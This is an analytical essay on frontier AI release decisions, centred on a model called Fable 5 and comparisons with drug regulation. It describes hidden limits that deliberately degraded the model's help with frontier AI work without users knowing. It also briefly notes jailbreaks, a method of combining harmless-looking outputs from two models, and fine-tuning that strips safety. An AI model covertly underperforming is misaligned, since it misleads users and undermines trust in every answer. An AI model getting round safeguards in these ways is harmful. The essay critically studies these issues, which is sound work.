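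Other experts were mainly interested in the product. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote that Fable 5 beat nearly every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, was also enthusiastic but found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Both comments appear in Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, an article mostly about those limits, which made researchers much angrier than the release did.

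### The limits that users could not see

In one paragraph of its 319-page system card for Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that it would deliberately weaken the model's help with building frontier models, such as designing the chips or computing systems used to train them (quoted in Willison, 2026). It could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or using a slightly retrained version. The company wrote that, unlike the cyber and biology safeguards, these limits "will not be visible to the user". It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

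The protest began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model so underhandedly. Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own research while sabotaging everyone else's research, which would increase its power without slowing frontier AI development. Lambert and Howard had long favoured openness, but Goldman reports that safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led the company's work on an AI scientist, objected too.

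Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype that laboratories use to justify acting like monopolists. If he is right, the hidden limits gave people a reason to see Anthropic's warnings as self-serving, though the company may have meant them sincerely.

The limits affected only 0.03% of traffic, but they caused far more distrust than that figure would suggest because nobody could tell which answers were affected. A programmer who gets poor advice from Fable 5 would normally assume it was a mistake. Once she knows that the model is sometimes set up to give poor advice, she has to consider that possibility every time its advice is poor.

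Anthropic reversed the policy almost immediately and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It explained, in remarks Willison (2026) reproduced on June 11, that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that building one takes time. Hidden limits could be narrower and block fewer harmless requests, and they let the company release the model sooner. Anthropic warned that the visible fallback that replaced them might produce more false positives.

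This is a real trade-off, but Anthropic had accepted the drawbacks of visible safeguards for cyber and biology requests, where the dangers were greater. Making the limits visible didn't satisfy everyone. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop them, and *Behold Mythos!* compared them to Microsoft forbidding developers to write competing software on Windows.

All of this evidence concerns a small group of experts, many of whom already had firm opinions about Anthropic. Their complaints suggest that concealment damaged trust more than the decision to release did, at least among people who follow AI closely.

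### What the polls can and cannot tell

Trust in AI companies was low before Anthropic withheld anything. In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) reported that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. In October 2026, Johnson (2026) wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most American voters still didn't trust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's interest.

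Only one of the polls asked about the Fable 5 dispute directly. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19, while the model was offline, who they trusted more to determine whether it was safe. Of these, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. People with an opinion therefore favored the government by about two to one, but the episode probably didn't change most people's trust much, because they knew little about it.

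The answer also depends on which task pollsters ask people to trust an institution with. For its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Morning Consult asked about trust to *use* AI responsibly. AI companies did better than the federal government, but distrust of them still exceeded trust by 14 points.

Comparisons of public opinion over time are unreliable here. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February. A YouGov (2026) poll found 71% on May 9 to 11, a month after Anthropic's warning, but the two organisations use different panels and questions. When YouGov asked a similar question three weeks later, the share was 71% among Democrats, 66% among Republicans and 59% among independents, so the overall share had probably fallen before Fable 5 came out.

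Other polls moved in both directions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The fall was steepest among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%. The question covers every business that uses AI, and Gallup also found growing fear of job losses. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. If opinion can shift that much in a month, comparing polls from before and after a single announcement gives little evidence of the announcement's effect.

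In May, after Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview and before it released Fable 5, it ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in America, while OpenAI ranked 68th (Axios, 2026). We can't tell from the ranking whether withholding the model helped, because Anthropic had also publicly refused that year to let the government use its technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

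None of these polls isolates the effect of withholding a model and then releasing it, and no study seems to. A simple experiment could measure it. One group would read only the April warning, a second would read the warning and the June release, and a third would also read an account of the evidence for the change. All three would then read a new warning and say whether they believed it and what they would do about it. If the second group took the new warning less seriously than the first, the tornado result would apply to AI. If the third group didn't show the same drop, developers would know that explaining the evidence helps.

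### Deserved and undeserved trust

Even a clear rise in trust would not be good news in itself, because people can trust a developer that doesn't deserve it. Suppose 50% of people believe a developer when it says a release is safe, whether or not it is. A publicity campaign might raise that to 80% in both cases. Polls would show more trust, but the developer would also mislead more people whenever it was wrong. It would be better if 80% believed it when the release was safe and 20% when it wasn't, which can happen only if people have evidence that differs between the two cases.

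The AstraZeneca vaccine shows that public confidence can recover further than the evidence warrants. The EMA's statement on March 18 seems to have restored confidence very quickly. Yet from the second week of April, 12 of the 28 countries in Jain and Lorgelly's study limited the vaccine to older people, because the balance of risks and benefits looked worse for the young. Older people were right to feel reassured in March, but a 25-year-old who felt just as reassured had more confidence than the later evidence supported.

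When the Johnson & Johnson vaccine returned, the main new safeguard was a warning about blood clots, which protects only people who receive it. In a follow-up survey that Salmon and colleagues mention, 17.5% of 1,845 people who had the vaccine after the pause said nobody had told them about the clots, though some may have forgotten. Because of the clots, the FDA restricted the vaccine in May 2022 to adults who couldn't or wouldn't take another COVID-19 vaccine.

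Distrust can be justified. If nobody had read Fable 5's system card closely, users would have trusted the model more in June, but they would have been wrong about what it was doing. Users' anger led Anthropic to change the product within two days.

The public seems to want evidence that would help it tell a sound release from an unsound one. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported making AI companies publish their safety test results, and 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Supporting a rule in a survey is easy, and people might feel differently if a review delayed a product they wanted. But only 9% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

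## The cases compared: criteria, checking and reversibility

Nearly all the decision-makers in these cases published some evidence when they widened access. Few had said beforehand what evidence they would need.

| Case | Said when access was restricted | Shown when it was widened | Who checked | Could anyone undo it? | Ground relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Possible misuse, no test named | Reader survey, detector, no misuse found | Partners bound by OpenAI's publishing rules | No | Danger overestimated, though copies elsewhere supported release better |
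| Fable 5 launch, June 2026 | Hacking ability, until safeguards were strong enough | Attacks on the new safeguards | Contractors, and a UK institute that had not finished | Yes | Better safeguards |
| Fable 5 reinstated, July 2026 | A bypass, until Anthropic dealt with officials' concerns | A classifier that blocks one technique | The department that had ordered the shutdown | Yes | Better safeguards |
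| Looser limits, August to November 2026 | Deliberate caution, no test named | Fewer blocked requests, and attack tests for cyber | Anthropic and its contractors | Yes | Better safeguards, and a similar model already on sale |
| Makena, 2011 | Sale allowed if a named trial verified a benefit | The trial failed | FDA and outside advisers | Yes, after four years | Expected benefit |
| Natalizumab, 2006 | Brain infections, until a study of trial patients reported | No new cases in about 3,100 patients | Independent committee, FDA's advisers | Future doses only | Benefits, with safeguards |
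| Alosetron, 2002 | Severe bowel injuries | Patient demand, a narrower group of patients | FDA and outside advisers | Future doses only | Benefits |
| Clozapine rules, 2025 | Loss of white blood cells | Few deaths, doctors who know the risk | FDA and outside advisers | Yes | Doctors ready, and benefits |
| Bird flu papers, 2012 | Harm from the methods, no condition | Authors' clarifications, a secret briefing | A divided advisory board | No | Danger overestimated, benefits larger |
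| COVID-19 vaccines, 2021 | Rare blood clots | Case counts set against benefits | US and European regulators | Future doses only | Benefits |

### Conditions set before and after the evidence

The FDA specified more of its criteria in advance than the others did. When it approved Makena, it identified the trial that had to verify the drug's benefit. For natalizumab, it named the study it was waiting for but didn't say what infection rate would be acceptable. OpenAI said in August 2019 what kind of news might stop it from releasing the full GPT-2, but not how much misuse would be enough. Anthropic and the Commerce Department each set conditions so loose that it could declare them met at any time. The flu board published its criteria eight months after it had voted.

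Setting a condition for Makena narrowed the argument over removing it, though it did not make the removal quick. Everyone agreed that the drug had failed its condition, so they disputed only the penalty. The flu board had no such condition, and its members disagreed about whether one of the papers was safe to publish. The two cases also differ in other ways, so the condition explains only part of the contrast.

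A developer that withholds a model can at least say who will test it, on what tasks and for how long, even when the danger is so new that nobody knows what numerical threshold to set. The FDA could specify the study for natalizumab without knowing the drug's infection rate.

Older industries set numerical limits on risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are test scores that trigger extra precautions. A score can show that a harm is possible, but not how likely or how severe it would be.

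No manufacturer can prove the aviation figure by flying. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of parts that seldom fail together. This is harder to do for safeguards against attackers, because a skilled attacker looks for a method that defeats several layers at once. A developer therefore could not credibly promise a one-in-a-billion failure rate, but it could keep a promise to run a particular test.

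Developers can also change a condition after setting it. *Silent Revision* (2026) looks for undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks. In one example, a promise not to release a high-risk model externally later became permission to deploy one if validated mitigations had reduced the risk. The new rule may be more sensible, but if a company doesn't disclose such a change, outsiders may not notice that it has released a model it once promised to withhold.

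### What would support each ground

| Ground | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger overestimated | A better estimate of harm that explains the old one | Attackers or later tests confirming the first fear | Government institutes with subject experts and secret intelligence |
| Better safeguards | The same attackers failing far more often than before | A universal jailbreak, or success by a team given more time | Testers with the final system and freedom to publish |
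| Defenders ready | Installed fixes, fewer successful attacks | Flaws arriving faster than users install fixes | Anyone, for published flaws, but only suppliers and users for installed fixes |
| Available elsewhere | A rival's model giving the same help on the same tasks | Attackers gaining from the new model anyway | A body with access to both companies' models |
| Larger benefits | Users achieving more than similar users without access | The best public model doing as well | Researchers with customers' cooperation |

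A developer that wants to show it overestimated a danger needs an estimate of harm as well as a new test score. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a written scenario, such as a cyberattack. The researchers estimate the risk without AI from historical incidents and expert advice, then estimate how much a language model adds. They also tested one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. A developer could plant errors in its own safety case in the same way, and if a reviewer missed them, the review would offer little assurance about the rest of the case.

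Companies have much more reason to re-examine a risk estimate when it keeps a product off the market than when it lets them sell. So even if every correction is honest, most of the mistakes they find will be overestimates of risk. A rule that schedules a second estimate in advance, whatever the result of the first, would remove this bias.

The common measure of a safeguard is the share of attacks that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that such rates often cannot support the claim that one system is safer than another, because the tests behind them differ or measure the wrong thing. Suppose that each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds 2% of the time. A company that allows one attempt per task will report 2%, while one that allows 50 independent attempts will report about 64% for the same safeguard. The results from Anthropic's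 automated attacker are good evidence because the company ran it against three models under the same rules. Anthropic's bug bounty figures have no such comparison.

The best evidence on defenders comes from public records of software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* compares the large US firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to that group, firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer than before to fix reported ones. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

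That last result is less impressive than it looks. The number of exploited flaws did not change, and doubling the disclosures would by itself cut the share from 1.4% to 0.7%. Most of the fall therefore comes from disclosing more flaws that attackers did not exploit. This is still reassuring, since disclosing a flaw also tells attackers about it. But the study does not show that attacks became rarer, and it cannot show whether users installed the fixes.

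It also measures what defenders gained while attackers lacked the model. That supports giving defenders a head start but provides little evidence about when it should end. Firms outside the programme got some indirect help. Independent researchers who had worked only on code from firms in the programme reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

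The evidence is thinnest on benefits. The AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI 10 Key Insights* (2024) pointed out that nobody agrees on what it means for an AI system to be effective, so a regulator would struggle to weigh benefits against harms. Developers have since published many customer stories, but these have no comparison group. When computing capacity is short, a developer could admit vetted applicants by lottery and compare those who got in with those still waiting. The lottery would add little burden, because some applicants have to wait anyway.

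### "Others already have it"

A developer that cites a rival's model to justify releasing its own can make the world more dangerous even if it describes the rival's model correctly. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, allowed for some comparison with competitors.

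A company making this argument must show that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not add meaningfully to the total risk. Rivals rarely publish enough about their safeguards to settle the second point. The third is true only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold. For example, in September, Trajectory Labs' testers combined harmless-looking pieces from Fable 5.1 with steps from a less capable model. For accidents, such as harmful medical advice, the argument fails because every additional user is another person at risk.

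Small steps can also add up. Suppose each developer may release a model that is 5% riskier than the riskiest one already available. After 15 releases, the risk is

1.05^15 ≈ 2.1

times what it was at the start. Six developers that each release a model every five months would get there in little more than a year, and every one of them could truthfully say that it had added only 5%.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a worse version, in which companies count the models they expect their rivals to release. Each company could then behave recklessly because it predicts that the others will. In June, Anthropic forecast that many companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. That forecast could support such reasoning, although Anthropic did not use it to justify selling Fable 5.

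A fixed baseline stops the drift. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* proposes that developers state whether they are comparing a model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. If a developer reports both comparisons, readers can see how much risk the model adds to that of existing models and how much the total has grown since before modern AI. Another useful rule, in OpenAI's framework, is that if the company lowers its safeguards because of a rival, it must say so publicly and keep them stricter than the rival's. Companies that followed this rule could not let their safeguards fall below those of the first careless company, though that company would still set the minimum for everyone.

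A developer should also not cite its own earlier releases for comparison, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Anthropic did with Opus 5, because it controls how small each step looks. It should count a rival's hosted model as available only while the rival keeps it online. Fable 5 became unavailable three days after its launch, and a company that had published weights because Fable 5 was on sale could not have withdrawn them. A rival's published weights are much stronger evidence of availability, but the comparison can still go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that other people can further weaken an open model's safety protections by fine-tuning it, so its risk on release day does not determine how much harm it will do.

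### Giving the checkers time and freedom

On June 10, the day after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic published proposals for how outsiders should check models like it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial interest in them and give it their unredacted risk report and most capable models. The evaluator would publish its disagreements. A government agency could seek penalties if the evaluator had too little time or access to do its work well.

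Anthropic launched Fable 5 while the UK AI Security Institute was still trying to break the model's safeguards. Other testers had finished, so the launch might have satisfied the proposed rule, but it shows why the rule needs a minimum number of days.

Anthropic also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign good ones to developers at random. Random assignment would also prevent a developer from leaving out a tester that had embarrassed it. Outsiders could suspect this happened with Mythos 5.1, which the UK institute did not get before release.

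The framework also proposes requiring a developer to publish its tests when it releases a model under materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. This rule might not have covered August's biology update, which changed the classifier on an existing model. It should cover changes made after a launch, because users and attackers face the new classifier whether or not the model has a new name.

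### How far a step can be reversed

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within about five hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter. The model had been on sale for three days, so few customers could have built much on it. After a year, hospitals, banks and software companies might depend on such a model, and a sudden shutdown could do serious harm. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this point in July about the businesses that already relied on AI products. A developer whose model was that widely used would probably give notice, negotiate and look for a smaller fix first. If it had published the weights, it could not withdraw the copies others had downloaded.

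The inequality used earlier for accelerated approval shows how much this matters. Suppose a safe release brings a benefit *b* each month for *T* months, and an unsafe one does harm *h* each month until the developer notices and withdraws it, which takes *d* months. If *q* is the chance that the release is unsafe, it does more good than harm on average when

(1 − *q*) × *b* × *T* > *q* × *h* × *d*.

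Suppose people would use a model for two years, and an unsafe release would do 100 times as much harm each month as a safe one would do good. The last column shows how strong the evidence must be for someone who starts out undecided, measured by how many times more likely the evidence is if the release is safe than if it is unsafe.

| Type of release | Months until the harm stops | Highest acceptable chance that it is unsafe | Evidence needed |
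|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, few customers depend on it | 1 | 19% | 4 to 1 |
| Hosted, many customers depend on it | 6 | 4% | 25 to 1 |
| Published weights | 24 | 1% | 100 to 1 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Evidence that justifies a first hosted release may be far too weak a year later for the same model on the same servers, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model quickly. The developer therefore has to keep gathering evidence after launch to justify leaving it online.

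The developer can also make withdrawal less disruptive. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 running as a fallback, so most Fable 5 customers had a substitute when the model was withdrawn. A developer could also warn customers in their contracts that a defined kind of incident will lead to suspension, and rehearse switching to the fallback.

The calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily and that somebody notices it. An attacker who needs a model only once, for instance to design a pathogen, may do all the damage before anyone can react. Being able to switch off the model helps little against such dangers, so a hosted release needs evidence almost as strong as publishing the weights does.

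Staged access can mislead in a similar way. A trial with vetted users shows whether the model is useful and whether it misbehaves on its own, but it gives almost no evidence of how criminals would use it, because the developer has kept them out. Months without an incident among 200 trusted organisations are therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to open to everyone.

Publishing weights also changes what a developer has to test. Toh and Jain explain that an evaluation covers one version of a model, while people who download it can fine-tune it, merge it with others or connect it to tools. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training. Before publishing weights, a developer should test the model with its safeguards removed and after a serious attempt to fine-tune it for the dangerous task.

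### Where the drug comparison fails

Half of the cases in the table come from medicine, and AI differs from medicine in several ways. Attackers adapt to safeguards, so a jailbreak rate measured in June may not hold for later attacks. Natalizumab's infection rate rose the longer patients stayed on the drug, but researchers could measure the new rate and expect it to hold for similar patients, because side effects don't adapt. Antibiotics are a partial exception, because bacteria evolve resistance, which is why doctors hold some of the newest ones in reserve.

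Drugs and AI models also differ in who bears the harm. A patient who takes natalizumab accepts a risk in return for a benefit to herself, whereas patients in a hospital that criminals attack with an AI model's help never agreed to the risk. User demand helped to bring back alosetron, but it is a much weaker argument for releasing a model whose risks fall mainly on people other than its users.

Nobody can randomly assign countries to have Fable 5 or go without it, as regulators can assign patients to a drug or a placebo. Even if someone could, an attack on shared software would reach both groups. Researchers can run controlled experiments on parts of the problem, such as whether novices with a model write better exploits than novices without it. The study of Project Glasswing also had a natural comparison group, the firms that Anthropic had excluded, although they differ from the other firms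 in many ways besides access.

Finally, a drug stays the same while researchers study it. Cancer drugs that won regular approval took a median of 3.1 years to get it. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 twice in five months, and at that pace some 15 new versions would appear before a trial of that length reported results. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A company's testing methods and security change more slowly than its products, so a regulator would have something stable to inspect, although a well-run company can still release a dangerous model.

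Carpenter (2024), who studies drug regulation at Harvard, adds that officials would have trouble defining the product they were approving, and that some harms from AI are too uncertain to assign probabilities to. He also notes that the risks may spread from one system or person to others.

### Where it holds

The same statistics apply to rare harms from drugs and AI models, so a few thousand failed attacks on a model rule out such harms no better than natalizumab's clean record did when the FDA first approved it.

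The commercial pressures are also similar. Makena's manufacturer earned money while the dispute continued, just as an AI developer earns money while a doubtful model stays on sale. In both industries, the company usually pays for the tests and knows more about the product than the regulator does.

Companies also tend to fall behind on their promises once a product is on sale, as the overdue confirmatory trials show. Drug companies promised those trials to a regulator that published the deadlines. There is no reason to expect AI developers to do better, since most of their promises aren't addressed to anyone in particular.

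### Should governments license AI models like drugs?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as the FDA requires of drugs. The White House soon softened his remark, but the remark revived an old argument about whether to require such proof.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wants mandatory third-party tests and a government power to block or reverse a release. His best argument is that detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the dangers, because nobody knew then what form they would take. Now that models can find and exploit flaws in real software, a regulator has something definite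 to test. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance.

In a debate that Shapira published, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, argued that AI companies should have to satisfy an "FDA for AI" because other industries have to meet safety standards before they sell their products. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends making developers demonstrate safety, and expects this to encourage them to release models in phases. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering approval rules, but lists preparations that governments should make first.

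The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA's system is valuable for the information it produces as well as for keeping bad products off the market. For example, the FDA required a second trial as a condition of approving the drug Makena, so the public learned when the drug failed it. No comparable rule requires an AI developer to find out whether its reasons for releasing a model were right.

Opponents answer that delay also kills. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites beta blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients years after Europeans, a delay estimated to have caused thousands of deaths a year. The article calls these losses an "invisible graveyard", because people blame regulators for bad drugs they approve and seldom for good drugs they hold up. The study of early access to cancer drugs supports the general point, since some patients lived longer because they did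 not have to wait. But the article also contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to reach approval with the 10 to 15 months a model lasts. The first figure starts at discovery and includes years of laboratory work, so it greatly exaggerates how long a review of a finished model would take.

Castro (2026) argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that American rules would not stop foreign developers or open-weight models, so determined attackers would get similar abilities elsewhere. This objection is stronger the longer the review takes. Open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, so a 30-day review would use up a small part of that lead, while a year-long review would outlast it.

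Castro also compares AI models to publishing, which American law does not normally subject to government approval. That argument works better against rules about which opinions a model may express than against a test of whether it can break into a power grid. His warning that technical decisions would become political ones is stronger, and he made it a month before the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5.

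After the shutdown, several critics concluded that the United States had acquired a licensing system without passing a law. The Cato Institute dislikes FDA-style approval but judged the informal version worse in some ways, because companies could not learn the standard, see the reasons or appeal. The Center for American Progress, on the political left, reached a similar view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It reported that in August the administration had finished its voluntary framework for frontier models and declined to publish it. The center accepted that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wanted Congress to require disclosure and court review.

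Dean Ball has opposed drug-style licensing, but his account of June helps explain why others want rules. *Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026) imagines a country with a large drug industry and no FDA, where a company restricts a dangerous drug and then sells it without using the government's voluntary review. When a few patients end up in hospital, the government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, the country goes from almost no regulation to an extreme form of it. Lawfare discussed a lighter alternative that Ball helped propose in the spring, a voluntary "kick the tires" review that would use CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office.

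The developers disagree about what should happen when a model fails. Under OpenAI's proposal the evaluator could not block a release, while under Anthropic's the government could, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). An evaluator that can only publish its findings is less open to political abuse, but it relies on the developer to give up sales because of a bad report. Makena's manufacturer did not give up sales even when its own trial had failed.

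Accelerated drug approval would suit AI better than ordinary approval, because it allows early access on incomplete evidence if the company has agreed to a further study. Many critics of an "FDA for AI" have the ordinary kind in mind, with years of trials before the first sale. An AI licence could copy the European version of accelerated approval, which lapses after a year unless the regulator renews it, but with a term of a few months. Developers would then have to keep producing evidence, and each review could be short because another would soon follow. The regulator would also have to be willing to let a popular model's licence run out, and the FDA took four years to remove a drug that had failed its only condition.
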